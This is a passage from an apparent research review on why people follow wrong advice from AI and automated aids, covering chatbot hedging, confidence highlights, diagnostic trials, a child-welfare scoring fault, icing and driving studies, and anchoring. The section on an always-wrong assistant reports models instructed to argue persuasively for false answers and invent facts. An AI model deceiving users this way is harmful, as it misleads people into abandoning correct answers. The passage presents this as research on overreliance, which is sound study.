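Ibrahim and colleagues say that language models can't yet express uncertainty reliably and often default to sounding confident. This would be most harmful on unusual questions, because someone used to seeing hedges on doubtful answers may take an unhedged answer about an obscure subject as a sign that the model is accurate on that subject.

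### Highlighting doubtful words

A highlight can show which part of an answer to doubt. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested such highlights on people choosing cars. In their first experiment, 90 people from Mechanical Turk chose the car with more cargo space for its length from each of five pairs of large cars. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5.

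The first four pairs were random, but everyone's last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the model often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down, as the task required. This made the car with the most space appear to have the least. People using the language model worked faster than the others. They chose about as accurately when its information was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

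In a second experiment, some people saw colours marking how confident the model was in parts of its answer. They spotted incorrect information much more often and made better choices. According to Passi and colleagues, the highlighting more than doubled accuracy and helped mainly when the model was wrong. It had little effect on most other measures.

Highlighting suits this task because it can mark a single figure, which a user can check with one more search. In Bo and colleagues' logic questions, the highlights fell on words in an argument. They marked uncertainty about which word came next, rather than about whether the argument was sound. A model might give "shows" and "suggests" similar probabilities, for example, when either would do. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had measured it.

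On the logic task, people who saw advice with highlights followed wrong advice 18 points less often and right advice 14 points less often than people who saw plain advice, although the second difference was not statistically significant. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. A warning that made people follow all advice less would produce a similar pattern. On the jar task, highlights made people less likely to adopt good advice completely.

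Passi and colleagues also describe an experiment on computer code that found a similar problem and a possible solution. Highlighting words that the model gave a low probability did not help programmers, but they worked faster and wrote code that passed more tests when the highlights showed what they wanted to know, which was where they would probably need to make changes.

Like the confidence scores in earlier experiments, highlights based on a model's own probabilities miss the mistakes about which it is confident.

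### An assistant that is always wrong

A chatbot may be repeatedly wrong on a subject it handles badly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice. Before the conversations, all participants read a general disclaimer that their adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically about what it told them.

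In the first two experiments, 251 psychology students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that on the first four questions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, which the student had felt very unsure about, it always argued against the student's first answer.

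| Model's record on the first four questions | Students persuaded on the fifth, with feedback | Students persuaded on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students became wary of a bad assistant only if they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Even then, most followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. But they were so unsure about the fifth question that about 40% would be expected to switch answers by chance.

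The third experiment made persuasion harder by using as the fifth question the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their confidence in these answers averaged 95%. An assistant that had always been wrong still talked 48% of students out of the correct answer without feedback, and 21% with it.

The students in the second experiment, who got no feedback, were still somewhat suspicious. Afterwards, those whose assistant was always wrong reported more frequent mistakes than those whose assistant was always right. But they had been just as willing to follow it on the last question. They had some doubts but did not take the last of the four steps described earlier, acting on their own judgment.

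People could also tell true claims from false ones to some extent when they knew something about the subject. The first conversation in the second experiment was about a question students had felt sure of. Among students who disagreed with the model, it persuaded 88% when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. The difference disappeared on the final question, which students had felt unsure about. This suggests that people will have trouble spotting false answers to unusual questions, because they are likely to know least about them.

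The third experiment also bears on whether fluent text makes errors more persuasive. Some students saw only a message stating the supposed correct answer. On the final question, where the assistant was always wrong, this message persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The conversations also included arguments and a chance to reply, among other differences, so the gap can't be attributed to fluency alone. Still, an assistant that can argue for a wrong answer is more misleading than one that only states it.

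A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone got feedback. On the last question, human advisers succeeded 33% of the time when they argued for a false answer and 65% of the time when they argued for a true one. GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time with a false answer and 78% with a true one, a difference that could be due to chance.

These experiments probably exaggerate how persuasive a typical chatbot is when it is wrong, because the researchers instructed the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to invent facts. An ordinary chatbot might admit a mistake when a user objects. The experiments show that a disclaimer does not replace feedback, but they can't show that the disclaimer had no effect, because they had no group without it.

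### Trials with doctors

Doctors might be expected to do better, because they can check a chatbot's answer against their own knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to correct recommendations, and the other half to recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Doctors with correct recommendations got the leading diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the others. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, they lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points in the cases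 that contained them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations.

The doctors still made errors after taking the course, but the trial can't show whether the course helped, because all the participants had taken it. The trial also had no group without AI, so the doctors given flawed advice may still have done better than they would have alone.

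Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, included a comparison without AI explanations. Among 111 medical students, misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

People also fail to use a chatbot's good answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a similar result among the general public. People helped by advanced models identified medical conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. A warning that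 made users generally more suspicious could make this problem worse.

### Questions that were unusual

In the trial with planted errors, the researchers chose where the model would be wrong, so an error could appear in a routine case as easily as in a strange one. The same is true of Bo and colleagues' logic questions and of the assistants that were always wrong. These experiments show how people respond to wrong answers, but not whether an unusual question makes people more careful.

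The 4Runner comes slightly closer, because the model had a weakness there. But the car, like the young defendants in an earlier experiment, was difficult only for the model. Nothing about it would have seemed unusual to a buyer, and the task was the same as in the four previous comparisons.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants some tasks that a language model could do well and others beyond its abilities. According to Spatharioti and colleagues' summary, the model made consultants more productive on the first kind and less accurate on the second. Any suspicions the consultants had were not enough to prevent this loss of accuracy. But a task can be too hard for a model without being unusual, and such a business problem may look like any other to a consultant.

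The most clearly unusual cases come from a study of rare diseases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the hospital admission records of 158 patients, each with one of nine rare blood diseases. The best model, o1-preview, included the right diagnosis in its ten suggestions for 70% of patients. All seven models did poorly on four of the diseases. Researchers had published less about these four than about most of the others, and those patients' records contained fewer words that pointed to the diagnosis.

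This fits the idea that models do worse on subjects that are scarce in their training data, but a disease's rarity alone is a poor guide to how well they do. The models did especially well on acquired haemophilia, which also has little published research. A doctor who distrusted the models on every rare disease would have rejected some good advice.

Yu and colleagues then asked 28 doctors to diagnose five cases each. The doctors first diagnosed each case on their own, then revised their answer after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and again after reading the model's reasoning. The suggestions helped recently trained doctors and those who did not specialise in blood diseases. Specialists, who had done well from the start, did not improve significantly.

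When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the doctors' answers usually failed to improve and sometimes got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The lack of improvement was partly inevitable, because only a correct diagnosis counted as an improvement and these lists did not contain one. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the doctors did not recover from a bad list than that the list misled them. They rated the bad lists as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they noticed a problem in time.

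The doctors may have had little else to rely on. In the hospital's records, cases that were hard for the models also tended to be hard for the doctors who had admitted the patients. The 28 doctors saw only rare diseases, so the experiment can't show whether they would have trusted the model more on common ones.

No experiment described here gave people both common and unusual questions and compared how they used a chatbot's right and wrong answers to each. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* notes that people may be more careful with certain subjects, such as medical guidance or company policies, but that none of the studies it reviewed varied the subject to find out.

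The review describes telling people where a model tends to fail as a more promising approach. It cites the descriptions of AI accuracy tested by Cabrera and colleagues as a success, but their results, covered in the previous section, were weaker than the review suggests.

### How far the results apply to newer models

The models in these experiments include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-5, none of which is current. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the experiments are a poor guide to how often people now receive wrong answers. Findings about how people respond to a wrong answer should remain valid longer, because in most cases the researchers decided which answers would be wrong. Findings about hedges and highlights depend more on the model, because hedges and highlights are useful only if they appear in the right places.

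Cues that make people follow less advice do more harm as errors become rarer. Suppose GPT-4o contradicts people's first answers to 100 logic questions. If half of its advice is wrong, the highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment would stop people from following about nine wrong answers and seven right ones. If only 10 of the 100 answers were wrong, it would stop them from following about two wrong answers and 13 right ones. These figures assume that people would react to the highlights in the same way in both cases, but a more accurate model would probably produce fewer highlights.

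Users of a better model also get fewer chances to learn where it fails. The students in Jones and colleagues' study became more cautious after seeing several mistakes within minutes, each shown with the correct answer. Someone who gets one wrong answer in a hundred and seldom finds out which it was has much less to learn from.

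## Studies in simulators, on test tracks and in working organisations

Most participants in the experiments so far answered questions on a screen, and following bad advice harmed nobody. Pilots, drivers and social workers know their work and have more reason to be careful. But the closer a study comes to real work, the less control researchers have over when the system is wrong.

### A fault in child-welfare scores

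In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a prediction tool. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which sends a social worker to investigate. The tool uses county records, such as a family's past contact with welfare services and the courts, to predict whether a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call. It shows the call worker a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more for any child, the case is labelled a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

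Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault returned zeros for information that the county did hold. The model could therefore score a family with a long record as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw up to December 2017 with the scores that the tool should have shown. Researchers could not ethically plant such errors in real reports of child abuse, so the fault gave them a rare natural experiment.

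The fault made some inputs unlike the model's training data, but the families were no more unusual than others. A worker could suspect a problem only if the score didn't fit the caller's account or the records.

The study covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. It left out reports that workers had no choice about, such as those alleging sexual abuse.

| Cases | Share screened in |
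|---|---|
| All cases, before and after the tool | About 45% |
| Cases that deserved the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Cases that deserved the mandatory label, after the tool | 71% |
| Cases that workers saw with the label | 66% |
| Cases that workers saw with the label by mistake | 57% |
| Cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

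Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of all labels, so they must have overridden less than 34% of the correct ones. They could tell right labels from wrong ones to some extent, but they still followed more than half of the wrong ones, which the need for a supervisor's approval may partly explain.

The screeners did better with scores that were too low. They screened in about the same share of cases that deserved the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. The investigations suggest this was good judgment. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

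Scores that were too high made less difference. Except at the very top of the scale, workers screened in families with overstated scores about as often as families with correct ones. This may be because wrongly ignoring a high score may leave a child in danger, while wrongly ignoring a low one causes an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges that found a different pattern. When human error distorted sentencing recommendations, the judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

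Besides seeing the score, the hotline workers had heard the call and could open the same county records that the tool used, where the information was correct. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. The tool gave no explanation and didn't display the figures it had used. If it had displayed them, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

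This doesn't prove that workers noticed errors in the scores. Someone who decided mainly from the call and the records would also screen in many high-risk families with low scores. Before the tool existed, workers already screened in 58% of the cases that would have deserved the label. The same problem arose with the young defendants, because people disagreed with the AI more often even if they had never seen its predictions. The hotline workers' decisions followed the scores more closely after the tool arrived, so they did use it to some degree, but the study can't show how much they used it in the cases with errors.

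The study also treats the corrected score as the right answer, although the corrected model makes mistakes too. A worker who closed a correctly labelled case may have known something that made an investigation pointless. The fault was not random, because a false zero changes the input only for families that had something on record, and those families may be easier to recognise as high-risk. Most of the errors were also small.

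### Icing advice in a flight simulator

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, and the right recovery depends on where the ice is. A pilot normally lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall but pulls back on the controls to recover from a tail stall. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of 386 airline pilots relied mainly on sight to detect ice. Pilots can't see the tail from the cockpit, and at night they see little of the wings.

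Bragg and colleagues also report a simulator experiment with an icing aid. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches, 16 of them with ice. A third of the pilots had no aid, a third had a *status display* that showed where the ice was, and a third had a *command display* that recommended a response. The information was right 70% of the time.

| Information from the aid | How often pilots stalled |
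|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Wrong information did far more harm than right information did good. If these rates applied to every encounter with ice, pilots with an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall in

0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% ≈ 39%

of encounters, more than the 30% without any aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time just to break even.

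*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, the journal report of this experiment, adds that inaccurate information was especially harmful in unfamiliar icing conditions. Pilots evidently did not become cautious enough in these conditions to protect themselves from bad advice. They may have doubted themselves more than the aid, or lacked a good alternative to its answer.

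Inaccurate information also did more harm on the command display. A pilot who learns that the ice is on the tail still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the diagnosis doesn't fit the aircraft's behaviour. A pilot who is given a recommended action can skip that step, which saves time but removes a chance to catch the error. Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may still be better when a pilot must act at once, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would be very dangerous.

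McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, later tested whether pilots would use such an aid better if they knew its confidence level. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a confidence level that the system updated continually.

Pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work.

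The reversals suggest why confidence information helped here when it did little for the census workers and radiologists in earlier experiments. Those participants gave a final answer, whereas a pilot can try a response, feel what the aircraft does and try the opposite. Knowing that confidence is low helps even a pilot who follows the advice, because it is a reason to watch for signs of failure and switch quickly.

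McGuirl and Sarter compared two groups that both had the aid, so their result doesn't show that pilots with the better display would have done better than pilots with no aid. The missing comparison with unaided pilots matters because wrong advice did so much harm in the earlier experiment. The pilots also flew one approach after another in a study about icing, while a pilot at work may meet serious ice rarely and unexpectedly.

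The benefit depends on good calibration, which is hard to achieve on unusual inputs. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a review of experiments on how AI systems present themselves, notes that the studies of displayed confidence used only simulated AI. In these studies, researchers decide how well confidence matches accuracy, which the designer of a working system cannot do.

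### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A self-steering car doesn't give advice in words, but if it doesn't brake, the driver may take that as a sign that nothing needs doing. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested what drivers do when that assumption is wrong.

The 106 participants worked for Volvo, though not on automated driving. Each supervised a self-steering car for half an hour as it followed another car round a test track, usually at 70 km/h. The leading car then swerved and revealed an obstacle in the lane, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car. Drivers had about three seconds to react. The obstacle was also briefly visible on a bend, 14 seconds before they reached it.

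| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation and reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | Brief instructions, no reminders | Six steered away; the car braked by itself for everyone |
| Second | 16 | Two-page manual, reminders to watch the road | Five hit the obstacle |
| Third | 60 | Half an hour of training, reminders to watch the road and, for half the drivers, to hold the wheel | 16 hit the obstacle |

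The first experiment showed how inattentive people can become when a car drives well. More than a third of the drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

Reminders largely kept drivers' eyes on the road. Shortly before the obstacle appeared, drivers with reminders were looking at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments, or 28%, still hit the obstacle. Reminders to hold the wheel didn't reduce collisions either. Nine of the 30 drivers who received them had a collision, as did seven of the 30 who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

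The third group had learned in training that the car could not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer round them. A rubbish bag in the lane is also easy to recognise as out of place. But many drivers waited too long for the car to deal with it. Of the 16 who had a collision in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver said they trusted the car because it "had acted error-free during the drive thus far".

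In terms of the four steps from cue to decision, these drivers noticed the cue but didn't understand it as a reason to take over. Victor and colleagues conclude that a driver must both watch the road and expect to have to act.

Inattention still played some part. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who hit the obstacle had looked away at some point in the last five seconds before it, compared with three of the 44 who avoided it. Across the second and third experiments, drivers who had a collision rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7, and the others at 3.8. These ratings are less direct evidence than they look, because drivers gave them afterwards, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may use trust to explain why they did nothing.

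In the second experiment, the car first failed after 15 minutes, when it drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not correct it. Five drivers still hit the bag a quarter of an hour later, even though the drift had given them a reason to be more cautious. Some of them may have learned from the drift that they did not need to intervene, because the car returned to its lane by itself if they did nothing.

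Nobody in these experiments drove without automation, so the results can't show how many people would have hit the obstacle in an ordinary car. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), a simulator study, compared driving with and without automation, using other hazards. Drivers supervising a system that steered and controlled speed began to brake or steer significantly later than when they drove themselves, and were closer to a collision by then.

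DeGuzman (2019) found a better response among 16 drivers who had learned to recognise situations in which the automation would fail. In the half-minute before such a failure, they changed where they looked. They also put their hands on the wheel and took control sooner than they did for failures with no advance sign, such as mechanical faults. Training can therefore help people act on a visible cue, although this small study measured preparation and speed rather than collisions. The Volvo drivers were also trained, but some had been trained two weeks earlier, and all had just spent half an hour in a car that followed the road almost perfectly.

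The test track may have made people too relaxed. Two members of the research team sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and some drivers said that hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been dangerous. A driver on a public road would have more reason to brake when in doubt, but might also have used the system for months without a problem.

### False alarms and experience of a warning

A warning system can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. False alarms give people a reason to ignore the next warning, while after a miss they have reason to doubt that no warning means no problem. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) cites evidence that false alarms can sometimes do more damage than misses. One plausible reason is that a person who checks a false alarm discovers the error,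 whereas a miss may never be noticed.

Their own experiment shows how people respond when more of a system's messages are false. Forty-one students looked for hidden military targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then reported a possible target with 75%, 50% or 25% confidence. These figures were accurate, so when the aid reported 25% confidence, three out of four images had no target. The students learned after each image whether they had been right.

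The table gives the results for the clearer images. The figures in its second and third columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Aid's confidence | Students reported a target | Real targets that they reported | Empty images on which they reported a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% of images | 81% | 63% |
| 50% | 52% of images | 64% | 40% |
| 25% | 34% of images | 59% | 26% |

When more of the aid's messages were false, students acted on fewer of them and missed more of the real targets. This may have been reasonable, since a message that is usually false deserves less weight. But when the aid's confidence was 75% or 25%, the students were right about 70% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always reported a target at 75% and never at 25%. Instead, they reported targets about as often as targets occurred, a common habit known as *probability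 matching*.

People can respond to what they hear about a system as well as to its record. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, though it performed identically. On the poorer images, students with the "advanced" aid reported more targets than the others when its confidence was 75% or 50%, despite getting feedback throughout. A good reputation may therefore delay the loss of trust that false alarms would otherwise cause, especially when people can't judge the evidence themselves.

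The radar experiment can't separate the effect of reading the aid's confidence from that of seeing how often it was right, because every student did both. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) studied this distinction using detectors of phishing messages, which imitate a trusted sender. People can be told how reliable a detector is (*description*) or find out by using it (*experience*). *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* describes a design that varied the two separately, by telling or not telling users the detector's true reliability and by giving or withholding feedback on their choices. The design also included detectors prone to false alarms and detectors prone to misses, in easy and difficult tasks.

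The distinction matters because people's impression of a system's reliability usually differs from the truth, as Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016) noted in a conference paper. Most users will have little or no experience of a failure that happens only on unusual inputs, so they have only a description to rely on. The test-track results suggest that a description alone can have little effect. Drivers had heard that the car would not detect an obstacle, but in their experience it seemed to handle everything, and more than a quarter of them had a collision.

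### Retail managers who override a model

Records from companies that let staff override a model's recommendations also show the results of many real decisions. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes data from a large retailer whose managers could change a predictive model's forecasts. Their selective changes improved forecasts when there was little historical data or conditions were very uncertain. A product with little history is close to an unusual input because the model has few similar cases to learn from.

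This is encouraging evidence that experienced people can improve on a model where it is weak. But the managers chose which forecasts to change, so the result doesn't show that a warning to distrust every forecast based on little data would help. Managers may have stepped in only where they knew something useful, such as plans for a promotion. Their changes could also make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from other people or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. In those cases, a warning might give a manager an excuse to choose a convenient number.

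In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied whether managers at the fashion chain Zara followed a system's recommended prices for clearance sales. According to UCLA Anderson Review, managers followed the system more after small changes to the information on the screen, even though the underlying calculations stayed the same. The same changes could also make managers more likely to accept a wrong price for an unusual garment.

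### Time, other information and frequency of failure

The three main settings differ in ways that help explain the results.

| | Child-welfare hotline | Icing simulator | Test track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Enough to look through records | Short, during a landing approach | About three seconds once the obstacle was in full view |
| Other information | The call and the correct records | The feel of the aircraft and, at best, a partial view of the ice | A clear view of the obstacle |
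| Frequency of failure | Most scores right or nearly right | Wrong 30% of the time in the first experiment | No failure, or one lane drift, before the obstacle |
| Response to failure | Overrode 43% of mistaken labels; largely unaffected by scores that were too low | Stalled 89% of the time with wrong information | 28% hit the obstacle |

The hotline workers, who had time and a good independent source of information, coped best, at least with scores that were too low. The pilots had little time and could see only part of the problem. Good information was not enough for the drivers, who could see everything they needed but had only seconds to give up their assumption about the car and take control.

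The pilots encountered far more errors than the drivers did, but wrong information still led most of them into a stall. A pilot who knows that an aid is often wrong still has to work out which advice to reject, and the updated confidence information in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment helped with that. When failures are rare, by contrast, people stop expecting to intervene. These comparisons are only suggestive, since the settings also differ in the task, the people and the consequences of a mistake.

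The hotline workers had another advantage, which was that all of them could have learned to read the records before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start work with a score already on the screen would catch the same errors, and suggest that new staff may need training in using the other information. An organisation's staff could therefore correct a new system well in the first years, and less well once the people who have worked without it leave.

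## Experiments on why people follow advice despite a warning

People sometimes follow an AI's advice even when they see a warning, or plain evidence that the AI is wrong. Researchers have proposed several causes and tested some of them by varying one thing at a time, such as the order in which people see the case and the advice. Most of these experiments used ordinary or merely difficult cases. None of the experiments put an outlier warning on an unusual input, so applying their results to such warnings is an inference.

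A rival explanation for each cause is that following the advice was sensible, because the AI was still more accurate than the person or checking wasn't worth the effort. An experiment can test this by changing something that doesn't affect how accurate the person or the AI is. If people then behave differently, sensible deference can't be the whole explanation.

### Anchoring on advice seen first

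*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A buyer who reads the model's price before looking at the flat may lower it only slightly. Of the four steps from cue to decision, anchoring mostly disrupts having a usable alternative, because the person never works out an independent answer. If anchoring matters, people who commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's should follow the AI less than people who see the AI's answer first.

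*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. The radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing it and could then revise their answer.

| | Advice from the start | Advice after a provisional diagnosis |
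|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The accuracy figures cover only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start followed more of it, whether it was right or wrong, so the gains from right advice and the losses from wrong advice nearly cancelled out. Across all these findings, they were 91% accurate, and the other radiologists were 90% accurate.

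Stronger evidence of anchoring comes from the red triangle that marked any finding to which the AI gave at least 60% confidence. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 20% of findings just below that level and 48% of those just above it. Among those who saw it later, the share rose from 25% to 40%. The AI's confidence differed by only a few points between these findings, so the triangle itself must have influenced the radiologists, and it had more influence when they saw it early.

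People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can become anchored to their own answer. Radiologists who had made a provisional diagnosis changed it in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion on a finding that the AI hadn't flagged (6% of the time, compared with 11%). Sticking with a first answer would help on an unusual input if that answer was good, and do harm otherwise.

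Fogliato and colleagues favoured X-rays on which experts had disagreed, rather than images that differed from the AI's training data, so the cases in this experiment were hard but ordinary. Anchoring was weaker on findings that needed urgent treatment, perhaps because the radiologists put more effort into those. Fogliato and colleagues also mention a similar earlier experiment, with laypeople, that found no anchoring.

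### Making people commit, wait or ask

If people follow bad advice because they see it before they have thought about the case, any delay that makes them think should help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such delays with 199 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient, although people could see it on the plate.

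Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds while the AI seemed to process the image, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Commit, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
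| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With the delays, people regained almost half of the accuracy they had lost because of wrong suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 19 points on meals the AI got wrong but, judging from the averages, fell from about 72% to 67% on meals it got right. Overall accuracy didn't improve. Because the gain was much larger than the loss, people probably became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as more reluctant to follow the AI.

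One group that saw the suggestion immediately also saw the AI's confidence, but only when the AI was uncertain. This display was the closest thing to a warning in the experiment, and it made no significant difference. Perhaps a cue that arrives with an answer comes too late to make people look for their own answer.

The three delays worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show whether people followed the advice because of anchoring or lack of effort. Each delay gave people time to form their own answer and also discouraged them from accepting the AI's without thinking. The AI's mistakes also concerned ordinary meals, so the delays may help less with unusual inputs. A person who waits 30 seconds in front of a strange X-ray may notice more but still not know what it shows.

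Participants rated the delayed systems as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Average ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. But the people who liked and trusted the system least tended to do best when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings could therefore end up with the one whose users catch the fewest AI errors.

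People who enjoy demanding mental work seemed to gain more from the delays than others. When a correct answer meant choosing both the right ingredient and its best substitute, the delays raised their accuracy from 2% to 11% in cases where the AI was wrong. Other people's accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

### Less effort when the AI is usually right

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. A reliable AI gives them less reason to make that effort. This would mostly affect whether they notice an unusual case, because someone who barely looks at a case won't see what is odd about it. If this explanation is right, people should spend less time on each case when the AI is better.

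For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. The recruiters had to pick candidates with enough mathematical ability for a software job, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew who was good at mathematics. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with feedback before the 32 decisions that counted.

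The table combines the published estimates with the averages for recruiters who had no AI.

| AI | Followed its recommendation | Time per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Always right | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They didn't open significantly more of the candidate's information, so they seem to have thought longer about much the same facts.

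Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on time. The difference between 75% and 74% correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a ten-point score that also reflected how confident they were, and even that result was borderline.

Both groups had read that their AI made its mistakes on candidates who were "close calls". Recruiters with the 85% AI had therefore been told which cases deserved a second look, yet on average they spent no more time than people without an AI. The statement they read resembles a general description of an AI's weakness more than a warning on a particular case. A close call is also nearly the opposite of an unusual input, since the candidate is near the dividing line rather than strange.

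Dell’Acqua's own model treats reduced effort as a rational choice. The AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and a number a measures how precise the score is. If a share p of all candidates are good, the probability that this one is good is

P = s^(a−1)·p / [s^(a−1)·p + (1−s)^(a−1)·(1−p)].

The recruiter can also find out for certain at a cost C, measured as a fraction of the value of a right decision. This is worthwhile only if P is between C and 1 − C.

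Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1. With a = 2, the recruiter checks 80% of candidates and makes 99% of decisions correctly. With a more precise AI (a = 3), the recruiter checks only 41% and makes 98.4% of decisions correctly. The recruiter is better off overall because halving the effort outweighs the slightly worse decisions, but the employer is worse off because it cares only about the decisions.

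An effective warning would change this calculation for a single case. With a score of 0.8 and a = 3, the candidate has a 94% chance of being good, so checking isn't worthwhile. If a warning led the recruiter to treat the score as less precise, with a = 2, the chance would fall to 80% and checking would be worthwhile. The recruiters' experiment didn't include such a warning, so it can't show whether people would respond this way.

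### The same weight on every case

Even an attentive person may treat all advice from one source alike. In the demand-forecasting experiment from *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people tended to blend their own estimate u₁ with the algorithm's estimate m in this way:

u₂ = w·m + (1 − w)·u₁,

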